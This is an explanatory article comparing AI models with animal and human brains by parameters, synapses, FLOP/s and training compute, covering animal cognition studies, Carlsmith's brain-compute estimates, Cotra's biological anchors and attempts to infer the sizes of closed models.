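# How the best AI systems compare with animals and humans in performance and brain size

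## Ngo's question and the units of comparison

Comparing an artificial intelligence (AI) system with an animal requires knowing what each can do and how large each is. Size here means some property of the animal's brain, such as the number of nerve cells, and some property of the AI program or of the computation that runs it. Researchers have made such comparisons for decades, mostly to guess when machines might match people.

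In October 2019 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, included this comparison in *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list of 30 open questions that Ngo thought people from other fields could help answer. In one question in the forecasting section, Ngo asks how the best systems so far compare with animals and humans in performance and brain size, and what animals can teach us about how cognitive abilities scale with brain size, learning time and the complexity of the environment.

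Forecasters need the comparison of brain size to make use of the comparison of performance. If ability rises with brain size across animals, then the size of an AI system suggests which animal it should match and how much it would have to grow to match a human. A squirrel monkey has 3.2 billion neurons and a human has about 86 billion, according to *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. A system equal to the monkey in size and ability would therefore need to grow about 27-fold to match a human. The human figure is uncertain, though. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) puts the range of estimates at 61 to 99 billion, so the factor could be anywhere from 19 to 31.

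The blogger Scott Alexander drew an inference of this kind in Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence*. If AI systems ever do the same thing as animal brains, Alexander wrote, their abilities should rise more or less in line with computing power, which grows tenfold every 5 to 12 years. At that rate, a 27-fold increase takes between 7 and 17 years, or less if developers also spend more each year. A far more elaborate version is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 method of biological anchors, which forecasts advanced AI from quantities of computation found in biology. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* takes four posts to summarise the reports around it, which run to hundreds of pages and estimate the year in which transformative AI will arrive. That method also needs an exchange rate, meaning how much computation an AI model should need for a task that an animal does with a given amount.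 *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* tries to estimate that rate from one task that both bees and AI models can do.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends brief electrical pulses (spikes) to other cells. A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and its strength can change with learning. A parameter is a number in an AI model that training adjusts.

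A neural network with two inputs, two units in a middle layer and one output unit shows why people compare parameters to synapses. Each input connects to both middle units, and each middle unit connects to the output, which makes six connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In this example, the input values are 1 and 0.5.

- The first middle unit has weights of 0.8 and −0.4, so it computes 0.8 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.
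- The second has weights of 0.2 and 0.6 and computes 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- The output unit has weights of 1 and −0.5 and computes 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35.

If the right answer was 1, training adjusts the weights slightly in whichever direction brings the output closer to 1. For example, raising the output unit's first weight from 1 to 1.2 raises the output to 0.47. The network stores what it learns in the strengths of its connections, and neuroscientists think brains do much the same at synapses. A negative weight corresponds to a synapse that inhibits the receiving cell.

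Each of the three units also has a bias, a parameter that it adds to its sum (zero here), so the network has nine parameters for six connections. In large models, weights outnumber biases so heavily that people treat the number of parameters and the number of connections as the same. A parameter is still only roughly like a synapse. A synapse handles spikes spread out in time, which a single multiplication leaves out, and some networks use the same parameter at many connections. *GPT-175bee*, a humorous post that measures AI models in bees, puts the recoverable information in a synapse at about five bits, while developers commonly store a parameter in 16. The post starts from about 140,000 neurons in one structure of the honeybee brain and assumes that each has 7,000 synapses, a figure borrowed from humans. The total is roughly a billion synapses, which the post counts as one bee, so a model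 with 175 billion parameters is 175 bees.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Each of the six weights in the small network requires one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the network takes 12 FLOP, or two per weight. Language models process text in tokens, units of about one short word, and each token takes about two FLOP for each parameter in use.

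"In use" matters because many models now have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, or piece of text. Total parameters are all those a model stores, and active parameters are those it uses for one token. A hypothetical model with a trillion total and 50 billion active parameters would store twenty times as many parameters as it uses for each token, and would need about 100 billion FLOP per token.

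### Three meanings of brain size

The first meaning is the number of stored connections, which are synapses in a brain and total parameters in a model. Even this count depends on how synapses are assigned to neurons. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron and halves the product, because every synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. With 86 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses each, that gives 300 trillion. If the 7,000 are only incoming synapses, there is no reason to halve, and the total is 600 trillion.

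Brain size can also mean operations per second, written FLOP/s. This can be calculated directly for a model. If the imaginary model writes 50 tokens a second, it runs at 5 trillion FLOP/s. The same model would run at a higher rate on faster chips, so the figure describes both the model and its hardware. Brains do not compute in FLOP, so a brain-compute estimate is an estimate of the FLOP/s a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a brain. Some researchers prefer traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a machine moves information between its parts.

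The third meaning is the number of operations over a lifetime of learning. Thirty years is a little under a billion seconds, so a human's total is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by about a billion. The counterpart for a model is training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, about three times as many as running the model, because the computer must also work out how each parameter should change. Training the imaginary model on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion, or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

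These measures can rank the same model and animal differently. An animal uses the same brain, running at the same speed, to learn and act throughout its life. A developer can train a model on thousands of chips for a few months and then run it on only a few. A model may therefore have fewer connections than a brain but use more operations to learn. The animal's lifetime total also leaves out evolution, which produced much of its brain's structure before it learned anything.

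### Whether ability tracks size in animals

Tegan McCaslin's study for AI Impacts tested whether the number of neurons predicts ability in birds and primates. The two lineages separated more than 300 million years ago, and their brains look quite different. Most of a mammal's cortex has six layers, with neurons in vertical columns, whereas the corresponding structure in birds, the pallium, has neither layers nor columns. If the number of neurons predicts ability across both designs, it is more likely to be a useful measure for machines, which are built differently from either.

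McCaslin chose two pairs of animals. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw have 3.2 and 3.1 billion neurons, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have 1.5 and 1.6 billion. McCaslin compiled descriptions from the scientific literature of how these animals and their close relatives behave in the wild, removed clues to the animals' identities where possible, and asked people to rate how cognitively complex the behaviour was. AI Impacts gives the number of participants as 83. The final version of the survey used answers from 77 paid online workers. A panel of six, including McCaslin, had answered a longer pilot.

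The two larger-brained animals scored higher than the two smaller-brained ones when the researchers weighted the categories of behaviour by importance. Participants did not systematically favour birds or primates. But nearly all of the size effect comes from tool use, where the larger-brained animals led by more than 3.5 points. The other three categories (navigation and shelter, social life, care of young) allow ten comparisons between a larger and a smaller brain, and only two gave a clear difference. The macaw scored higher than the owl monkey on social life and lower on navigation.

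Tool use is a weak basis for the result. McCaslin found no reports of it in the wild for the owl monkey or the grey parrot and scored it as absent, but grey parrots use tools in captivity, and field researchers have studied both animals less than the squirrel monkey. The ratings are also impressions from people who were mostly not experts. McCaslin (2019), in *Primates vs birds*, says that nobody had validated the method.

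Controlled experiments avoid that problem. The largest, a 2014 study by MacLean and co-workers, tested self-control in 567 animals from 36 species. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go round to an end instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the "A-not-B" task, the experimenter moves food from one container to another in full view, and the animal has to search the new container instead of the old one. Absolute brain size predicted success best. Brain size relative to body size, long the favourite measure, had no significant effect across the whole sample.

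Only seven of the 36 species were birds, so Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, ran the cylinder task on three members of the crow family. Five ravens succeeded on every trial, as chimpanzees had, although a raven's brain is about 26 times smaller than a chimpanzee's. Jackdaws scored 97 percent and gorillas 94 percent, although a gorilla's brain is about 94 times larger than a jackdaw's. These results rule out brain volume as a general measure of ability, even for a skill this simple. They do not show that ravens and chimpanzees are equally able, because a task on which several species score close to 100 percent cannot rank them.

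The result is weaker evidence against using neuron count than against using brain volume, because birds pack neurons tightly. In AI Impacts' data, the macaw's brain weighs 20.7 grams and the squirrel monkey's weighs 30.2 grams, but they have almost the same number of neurons. Volume is a poor guide to neuron count among mammals too. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells* reports that a bear's cortex is about ten times the size of a cat's but has roughly as many neurons.

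The elephant complicates comparisons based on total neuron count. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) dissolved the brain of one African elephant into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. They found three times as many neurons as in a human brain, but 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for helping control movement.

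| | Brain mass | All neurons | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

Humans have about a third as many neurons as elephants, so a forecaster who went by total neurons would rank humans well below elephants. Counting only cortical neurons puts humans ahead, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that this is the number that matters. They had earlier proposed the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum, but elephants have more of those neurons than humans do. The researchers also acknowledge that the cerebellum contributes to cognition. The choice of the cortex is therefore partly a revision to fit the elephant data, and it needs support from animals whose data did not prompt it.

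For years, whales seemed to contradict the theory. One published estimate gave the pilot whale more than 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the human number, and Alexander named it as the problem with the whole theory. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, then applied the elephant method to a minke whale and counted 3.2 billion cortical neurons. An older study had estimated 12.8 billion after counting at most 215 neurons per brain. They suspect that the pilot whale estimate also came from counting too few neurons. This makes the strongest counterexample much weaker, although they studied only one minke whale and no one has yet recounted the pilot whale's neurons by this method.

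Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) had used the whales as an argument against neuron counts in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, but they withdrew that argument after the new result. They still consider the counts a noisy guide. Body mass alone explains about 80 percent of the variation in forebrain neuron numbers across mammals, so some of those neurons may serve the needs of a larger body, which a language model does not have. Evidence from within species is mixed. Guppies bred for bigger brains do better on some tests, but a study of laboratory mice found no such link. Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that combined measured neuron counts with statistics that account for common ancestry. It found that birds with more neurons invent more ways of feeding, though this is a narrow kind of behaviour.

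The meaning of "ability" is a further difficulty, because an animal's rank depends on the task as well as on the brain. In *Self-control has a social role in primates*, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) examined five tasks that researchers had used to test inhibition and found that the scores fell into two separate groups. On the A-not-B task, only monkeys and apes beat chance.

There is less animal evidence on learning time and environment, the other variables in Ngo's question. AI Impacts notes that species which take longer to develop, and whose parents invest more in them, usually learn better. But long childhoods tend to come with large brains, so their effects are hard to separate. Experiments within a single species give clearer evidence. New Caledonian crows that had practised following a human hand did significantly better at A-not-B than untrained ones. Clark's nutcrackers improved over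 ten trials of the cylinder task, apparently because they were learning about transparent surfaces, and the ravens that matched chimpanzees had known such surfaces since they were young. Experience changed scores without changing brain size, so a fair test of an AI system against an animal has to account for what each has already learned.

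## Estimating how much a brain computes

Researchers estimate a brain's FLOP/s from things they can count or measure, such as synapses, spikes and energy use, because they can't calculate it from the brain's design, as developers can for an AI model. They disagree mostly about how to convert these quantities into computation.

### Counting signals instead of operations

AI Impacts put off the problem by estimating how much a brain communicates, in TEPS. The measure comes from a benchmark in which a computer searches a large random network and counts the links it follows each second. A brain cannot run the benchmark, but it is already a network, as Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, points out, so one can count the spikes that cross its synapses. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes per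 second:

- Low estimate: 1.8 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 0.18 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.
- High estimate: 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 2 spikes per second = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

The best supercomputer on the benchmark at the time, Sequoia, reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The brain's estimated performance was between about one and thirty times Sequoia's.

Nobody has measured how often synapses carry spikes, so AI Impacts used the average firing rate of neurons. The two rates would differ if neurons that fire more often had more synapses. The estimate also leaves out communication inside a neuron. In addition, the benchmark's networks have about 32 links per node, while the brain has thousands per neuron.

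To turn TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. Dividing by that ratio gives the brain about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. (AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites the mean, 1.7, in its text but divides by 1.9 in a footnote. The choice changes the result by 12 percent, which hardly matters in a range this wide.)

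The conversion works only if brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as supercomputers, and AI Impacts has not investigated whether they do. The conversion counts about 530 operations for every spike that reaches a synapse. Engineers created the TEPS benchmark because supercomputers had become far better at arithmetic than at moving data, so a ratio taken from those machines probably overstates how much arithmetic the brain does.

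### Emulating a brain and matching its performance

Published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts, which has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. The estimates differ partly because researchers have answered different questions. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain, meaning to simulate its workings closely enough that the simulation behaves like the original. Their figures were 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for the electrical behaviour inside each neuron, and 10²⁵ if the simulation also tracks the cell's chemistry.

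Matching a brain's performance can take much less computation than emulating the brain, because a program only has to produce the right answers. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers mentally uses a great many spikes. An emulation would have to reproduce them, but a computer can do the multiplication in one FLOP. This example comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

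Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. That many may not be necessary, since a more efficient design might need far fewer. He used four methods to estimate how many would be enough.

### The mechanistic method

This method adds up the cost of modelling the signals between cells, and Carlsmith gives it the most weight. The first item is the effect of spikes at synapses:

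- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reaching synapses each second.
- 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second per neuron. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, mainly because spikes use so much energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of just 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings that show higher rates may be misleading, because recording methods tend to pick out the most active cells.

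A simple model needs only one FLOP per spike. A spike either arrives or does not, so the model adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron, without the multiplication that an artificial network performs at each weight. The upper figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications. For instance, the effect of a spike rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one researcher allots at least 40 FLOP to that.

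The model must also decide when each neuron fires. This looks cheap at first, since a brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons. But in this sum a synapse costs nothing until a spike arrives, which happens once a second or less, whereas the model may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second. The cost depends on how detailed the model of a neuron is:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
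|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, as in artificial networks | 1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model (two equations, many realistic firing patterns) | 13 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model (currents through the cell membrane) | 120 | 10,000 | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network imitating a detailed simulated neuron | about 10⁷ | 1,000 | about 10²¹ |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than is needed and uses it as the high end, so firing decisions also take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range for learning is similar, because a learning step in AI systems takes about as much additional compute as running the network, and many of the brain's long-term changes happen slowly. Other signals, such as diffusing chemicals or signals from non-neuronal cells, are mostly slower or less precise, and Carlsmith expects them to add little. The three ranges add up to 3 × 10¹³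 to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but the inputs are too rough for the factor of three to matter. Middle values of 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike give about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the Izhikevich model adds about the same amount.

The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to this range. In 2020 David Beniaguev and co-workers trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and the networks needed seven layers to do it well. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. This suggests that dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, do a lot of computing of their own.

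Carlsmith doubts that the brain needs anything like 10²¹ FLOP/s. A smaller network might predict the neuron equally well, and the amount of computation needed to predict a thing is a poor guide to what the thing can do. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though the hurricane cannot do the supercomputer's work. Another argument is that the branching of dendrites adds little computation. If a threshold-like function takes 10 FLOP, a neuron that adds 1,000 inputs and applies the function once takes 1,010 FLOP. Giving the neuron ten branches, each of which applies its own function to the sum of 100 inputs, raises the total only to 1,120.

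That argument is weaker than it looks because it counts computation for all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas Carlsmith's main sum counts an input only when a spike arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond even when no spikes arrive, having 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could raise the total by a similar factor. Likewise, counting one FLOP per millisecond at each synapse, instead of one per spike, gives 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for synapses alone.

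Other arguments favour lower estimates. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a program might reproduce what a group of them does without modelling each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger overall.

### The functional, limit and communication methods

The functional method estimates how much computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, energy use or something else, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output more fully need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.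 *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) scales this up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Another estimate is based on the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because people recognise more kinds of object than the classifier and cope better with unusual pictures. If classification occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, and the visual cortex holds 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, the whole brain would perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls such inputs "very made-up" and doubts that the 1 percent has a definite meaning, comparing it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

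The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on the computing power needed to match a brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, and one FLOP can replace one such operation, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. Neither condition has to hold, since in theory a computer can do almost any calculation while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith relies more on evidence that brains are far less efficient than the physical limit allows. A single cortical spike uses tens of billions of times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

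AI Impacts used the communication method in its TEPS estimate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also used it, but compared the brain's internal communication with that of a V100, a chip that then cost about $10,000. He found that the brain's communication was no better than the chip's, which would suggest that the brain computes at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts' figure is at least a hundred times higher, and Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

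Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. These are personal judgements. The experts Carlsmith consulted were not a representative sample, and he suspects they were skewed towards people who expect low numbers. Neuroscience has no consensus on the question. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of the report nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. A computer with enough FLOP/s would also need memory, fast connections and above all the right software to be as capable as a person.

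Later work has mostly adopted this estimate instead of testing it. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10¹⁵, while *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, multiplies that figure by 10 to 100 because the brain is so efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, give or take a factor of ten, and says the question has "no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher figure, from about 10¹⁷ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸. This assumes a rate of 1,000 to 2,000 cycles a second, the fastest a neuron could fire, but real neurons average about a thousandth of that or less.

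### From a brain estimate to a forecast

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra needed the estimate for the biological anchors method. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asks how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with 2020 methods. The framework treats computation as the key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, so the forecast date is the year when a developer can afford enough of it, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

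According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra adopted the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and combined several guesses about how much computation training would take. One guess, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Another, the evolution anchor, is the total computation performed by all the animals in our ancestry, most of them about as simple as a nematode worm. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, its median is about 10⁴¹ FLOP, and Cotra gave it a weight of 10 percent.

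Between these extremes, Cotra considered roughly brain-sized models that learn from tasks of different lengths. A model that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 10¹⁵ FLOP on a one-second task and 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on a one-hour task. If it needs the same number of examples either way, training on hour-long tasks takes 3,600 times as much computation. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), Cotra said that the estimates of training computation spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's range accounts for only four of those orders of magnitude.

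Cotra also had to guess how far AI methods lagged behind the brain, and settled on a factor of about 300, with a range from 30 to 3,000 (2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one). Multiplying the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP by 300 would give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra based the guess on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines, which do worse than kidneys, and solar panels, which do better than leaves, and also considered the energy efficiency of the V100 chip.

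In a reader comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons have little to do with the learning algorithms of 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. The objection looks right. Cotra's own forecast assumes that algorithms improve by about 30 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 190 over twenty years. A method that gives similar answers before and after a 190-fold improvement cannot establish that the gap is 300-fold.

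### The 2026 dispute

Cotra's central forecast fell in the 2050s, which looked late by 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander attributes the error to underestimating the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, because computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient. Cotra had in effect allowed for the growth in computation but left out the progress in algorithms.

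Cotra said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Later work found faster progress on harder tasks. Even the unadjusted trend is only about 1.7-fold a year, so both the source and her adjustment made her estimate too low.

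As a simplified calculation, suppose that developers steadily close the gap of twelve orders of magnitude that Alexander mentions. This would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. Raising the brain estimate tenfold would add less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster. Alexander is therefore right that a modest error in the brain estimate would not explain the late date. But if the brain needed 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, closing the gap would take 11 years longer at the slower rate.

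Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, had rejected the approach. By Alexander's account, Yudkowsky did not trust the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of extrapolation would have built an aeroplane in 1900. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first. Alexander replies that no such shift had occurred by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. He adds that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

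Yudkowsky's defenders respond that letting models compute for longer before they answer was just the kind of change he had in mind, since it brought large gains without the usual growth in training. Others reply that this was a one-off gain that soon becomes expensive. The defenders also object to the averaging. Combining several estimates reduces error only if each has some connection to the truth, and they see no reason why the amount of computation nematodes do should be relevant to how much computation it takes to train an AI system. This second objection is stronger, because the fact that two extreme guesses cancel out is no evidence that the guess in the middle is correct.

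The record so far tests Cotra's growth rates but provides very little evidence about Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Putting the observed rates into a later version of the model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023, moves its forecast date to 2030, but this is still a forecast, not an observation of how much computation was needed. Even knowing how much computation it took to train a transformative system would not settle the brain estimate, because the model multiplies that estimate by a guess about AI's inefficiency. A brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with AI 300 times less efficient gives the same training computation as a brain at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with AI 30 times less efficient. Separating the two factors requires comparing an animal and an AI model on a task both can do, as the bee comparison attempts.

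## Setting the size of current models beside brains

The largest model whose parameters anyone can download is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. Most of the parameters are in 896 blocks called experts, and each token goes through 16 of them.

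Open models released since then have been smaller. Alibaba responded in August with a model that had 2.4 trillion parameters (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*), and the French company Mistral released one with 1 trillion in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The model MiniMax is building would also be smaller, with 2.7 trillion (The Next Web, *MiniMax is building China’s biggest AI model yet*).

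The table compares K3 with four animals. The rough bee figure comes from *GPT-175bee*, and the human range comes from Carlsmith. The mouse and cat figures cover only the cortex and come from *The Cat is Out of the Bag*, a 2009 paper in which IBM researchers simulated a network as large as a cat's cortex.

| | Synapses | Compared with K3's total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee (one brain structure) | about 10⁹ | 2,800 times fewer |
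| Mouse (cortex) | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 22 times fewer |
| Cat (cortex) | 6.1 × 10¹² | 2.2 times more |
| Human | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 36 to 360 times more |

K3 therefore falls between a mouse and a cat. By active parameters, it is slightly smaller than a mouse's cortex.

### Inferring undisclosed sizes

In Moonshot's own tests, K3 performed worse than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best public models at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose the sizes of those models, so outsiders have to infer them.

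A model's speed is one clue to its size. To write a token, a computer has to read all the active parameters from memory. Suppose a model writes 62 tokens a second on a chip that can read 8 trillion bytes a second. The chip can then read at most 129 billion bytes per token, so the model can have at most 129 billion active parameters if each takes one byte, or 258 billion if each takes half a byte. Outsiders usually don't know how many bytes each parameter takes or how many chips share the work. Prices are another clue, but they include an unknown profit margin.

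Estimates of a model's active parameters can be far off even when its design is known. Before Moonshot published its technical report, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated that K3 had 50 billion active parameters, which is 16/896 of 2.8 trillion. The true number is twice as high, because a model also has parts that every token uses.

Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer a model's total size from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model may get better at reasoning without getting larger, but it can't work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store it. If the plausible range is 500 years, the answer takes about nine bits, which requires at least four or five parameters at two bits per parameter. Recalling more such facts therefore requires more parameters.

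Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many are about when an institution was founded, and others are about a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into tiers. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. Li then tested open models of known size and fitted a straight line to their scores against the logarithm of their parameter counts. This line can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score.

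The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two other researchers reran Li's code and got about 1.5 trillion, with a 90 percent range of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They had made two changes:

- They removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Of the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 named someone who shared a name with another published researcher.
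- They removed a floor in the scoring. Li's code deducted a point for each wrong answer but never let the score for a tier fall below zero, although the paper said that it did.

The floor mattered far more. Small models guess wrongly on most hard questions, so without a floor their scores fall well below zero. The floor made these models look better than they were. This made the line relating score to size too flat, so each extra point implied too large an increase in size. Ten extra points implied 4.8 times as many parameters with the floor and 2.3 times as many without it. Removing the floor alone cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters.

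Li accepted the criticism and revised the paper. The new version has no penalty for wrong answers, drops 89 questions and uses 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, or about a factor of three either way. Its estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion.

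The threefold band is probably still too narrow, because it assumes the scoring rule is right. Li reports that changing the penalty moves the estimates for closed models by a factor of two or three but barely affects how well the line fits the open models, so that fit can't show which rule is right. The estimates are also very sensitive to anything else that affects the score, since five more points double the estimated size. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before answering raised its score by 17.3 points, which made its estimated size twelve times larger. Claude Opus 4.8 is estimated to be about a quarter the size of Opus 4.5, probably because it declines to answer more often.

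Only two of the open models have more than about a trillion parameters, so the line is least reliable in the range where the closed models lie. K3 came out too late for Li's calibration, and testing it would add a known point in that range. On current estimates, the best closed models could have anywhere from about one trillion to more than ten trillion parameters. That is between a hundredth and a tenth, or a little more, of the number of synapses in a human brain, using the low count of 10¹⁴.

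### The same comparison in four units

K3's published size allows a more exact comparison, except for training, where the best figure concerns Anthropic's Claude models.

| Unit | AI model | Human brain | Brain divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | 2.8 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 36 to 360 |
| Storage, in bits | 5.6 × 10¹² to 1.0 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 47 to 840 |
| Running, in FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 78 |
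| Training, in FLOP | up to 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ | 0.01 or more |

The storage figures for models come from two studies that Li cites. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and found that the models could store about 2 bits per parameter. John Morris and co-workers measured how much models memorise and found about 3.6 bits per parameter.

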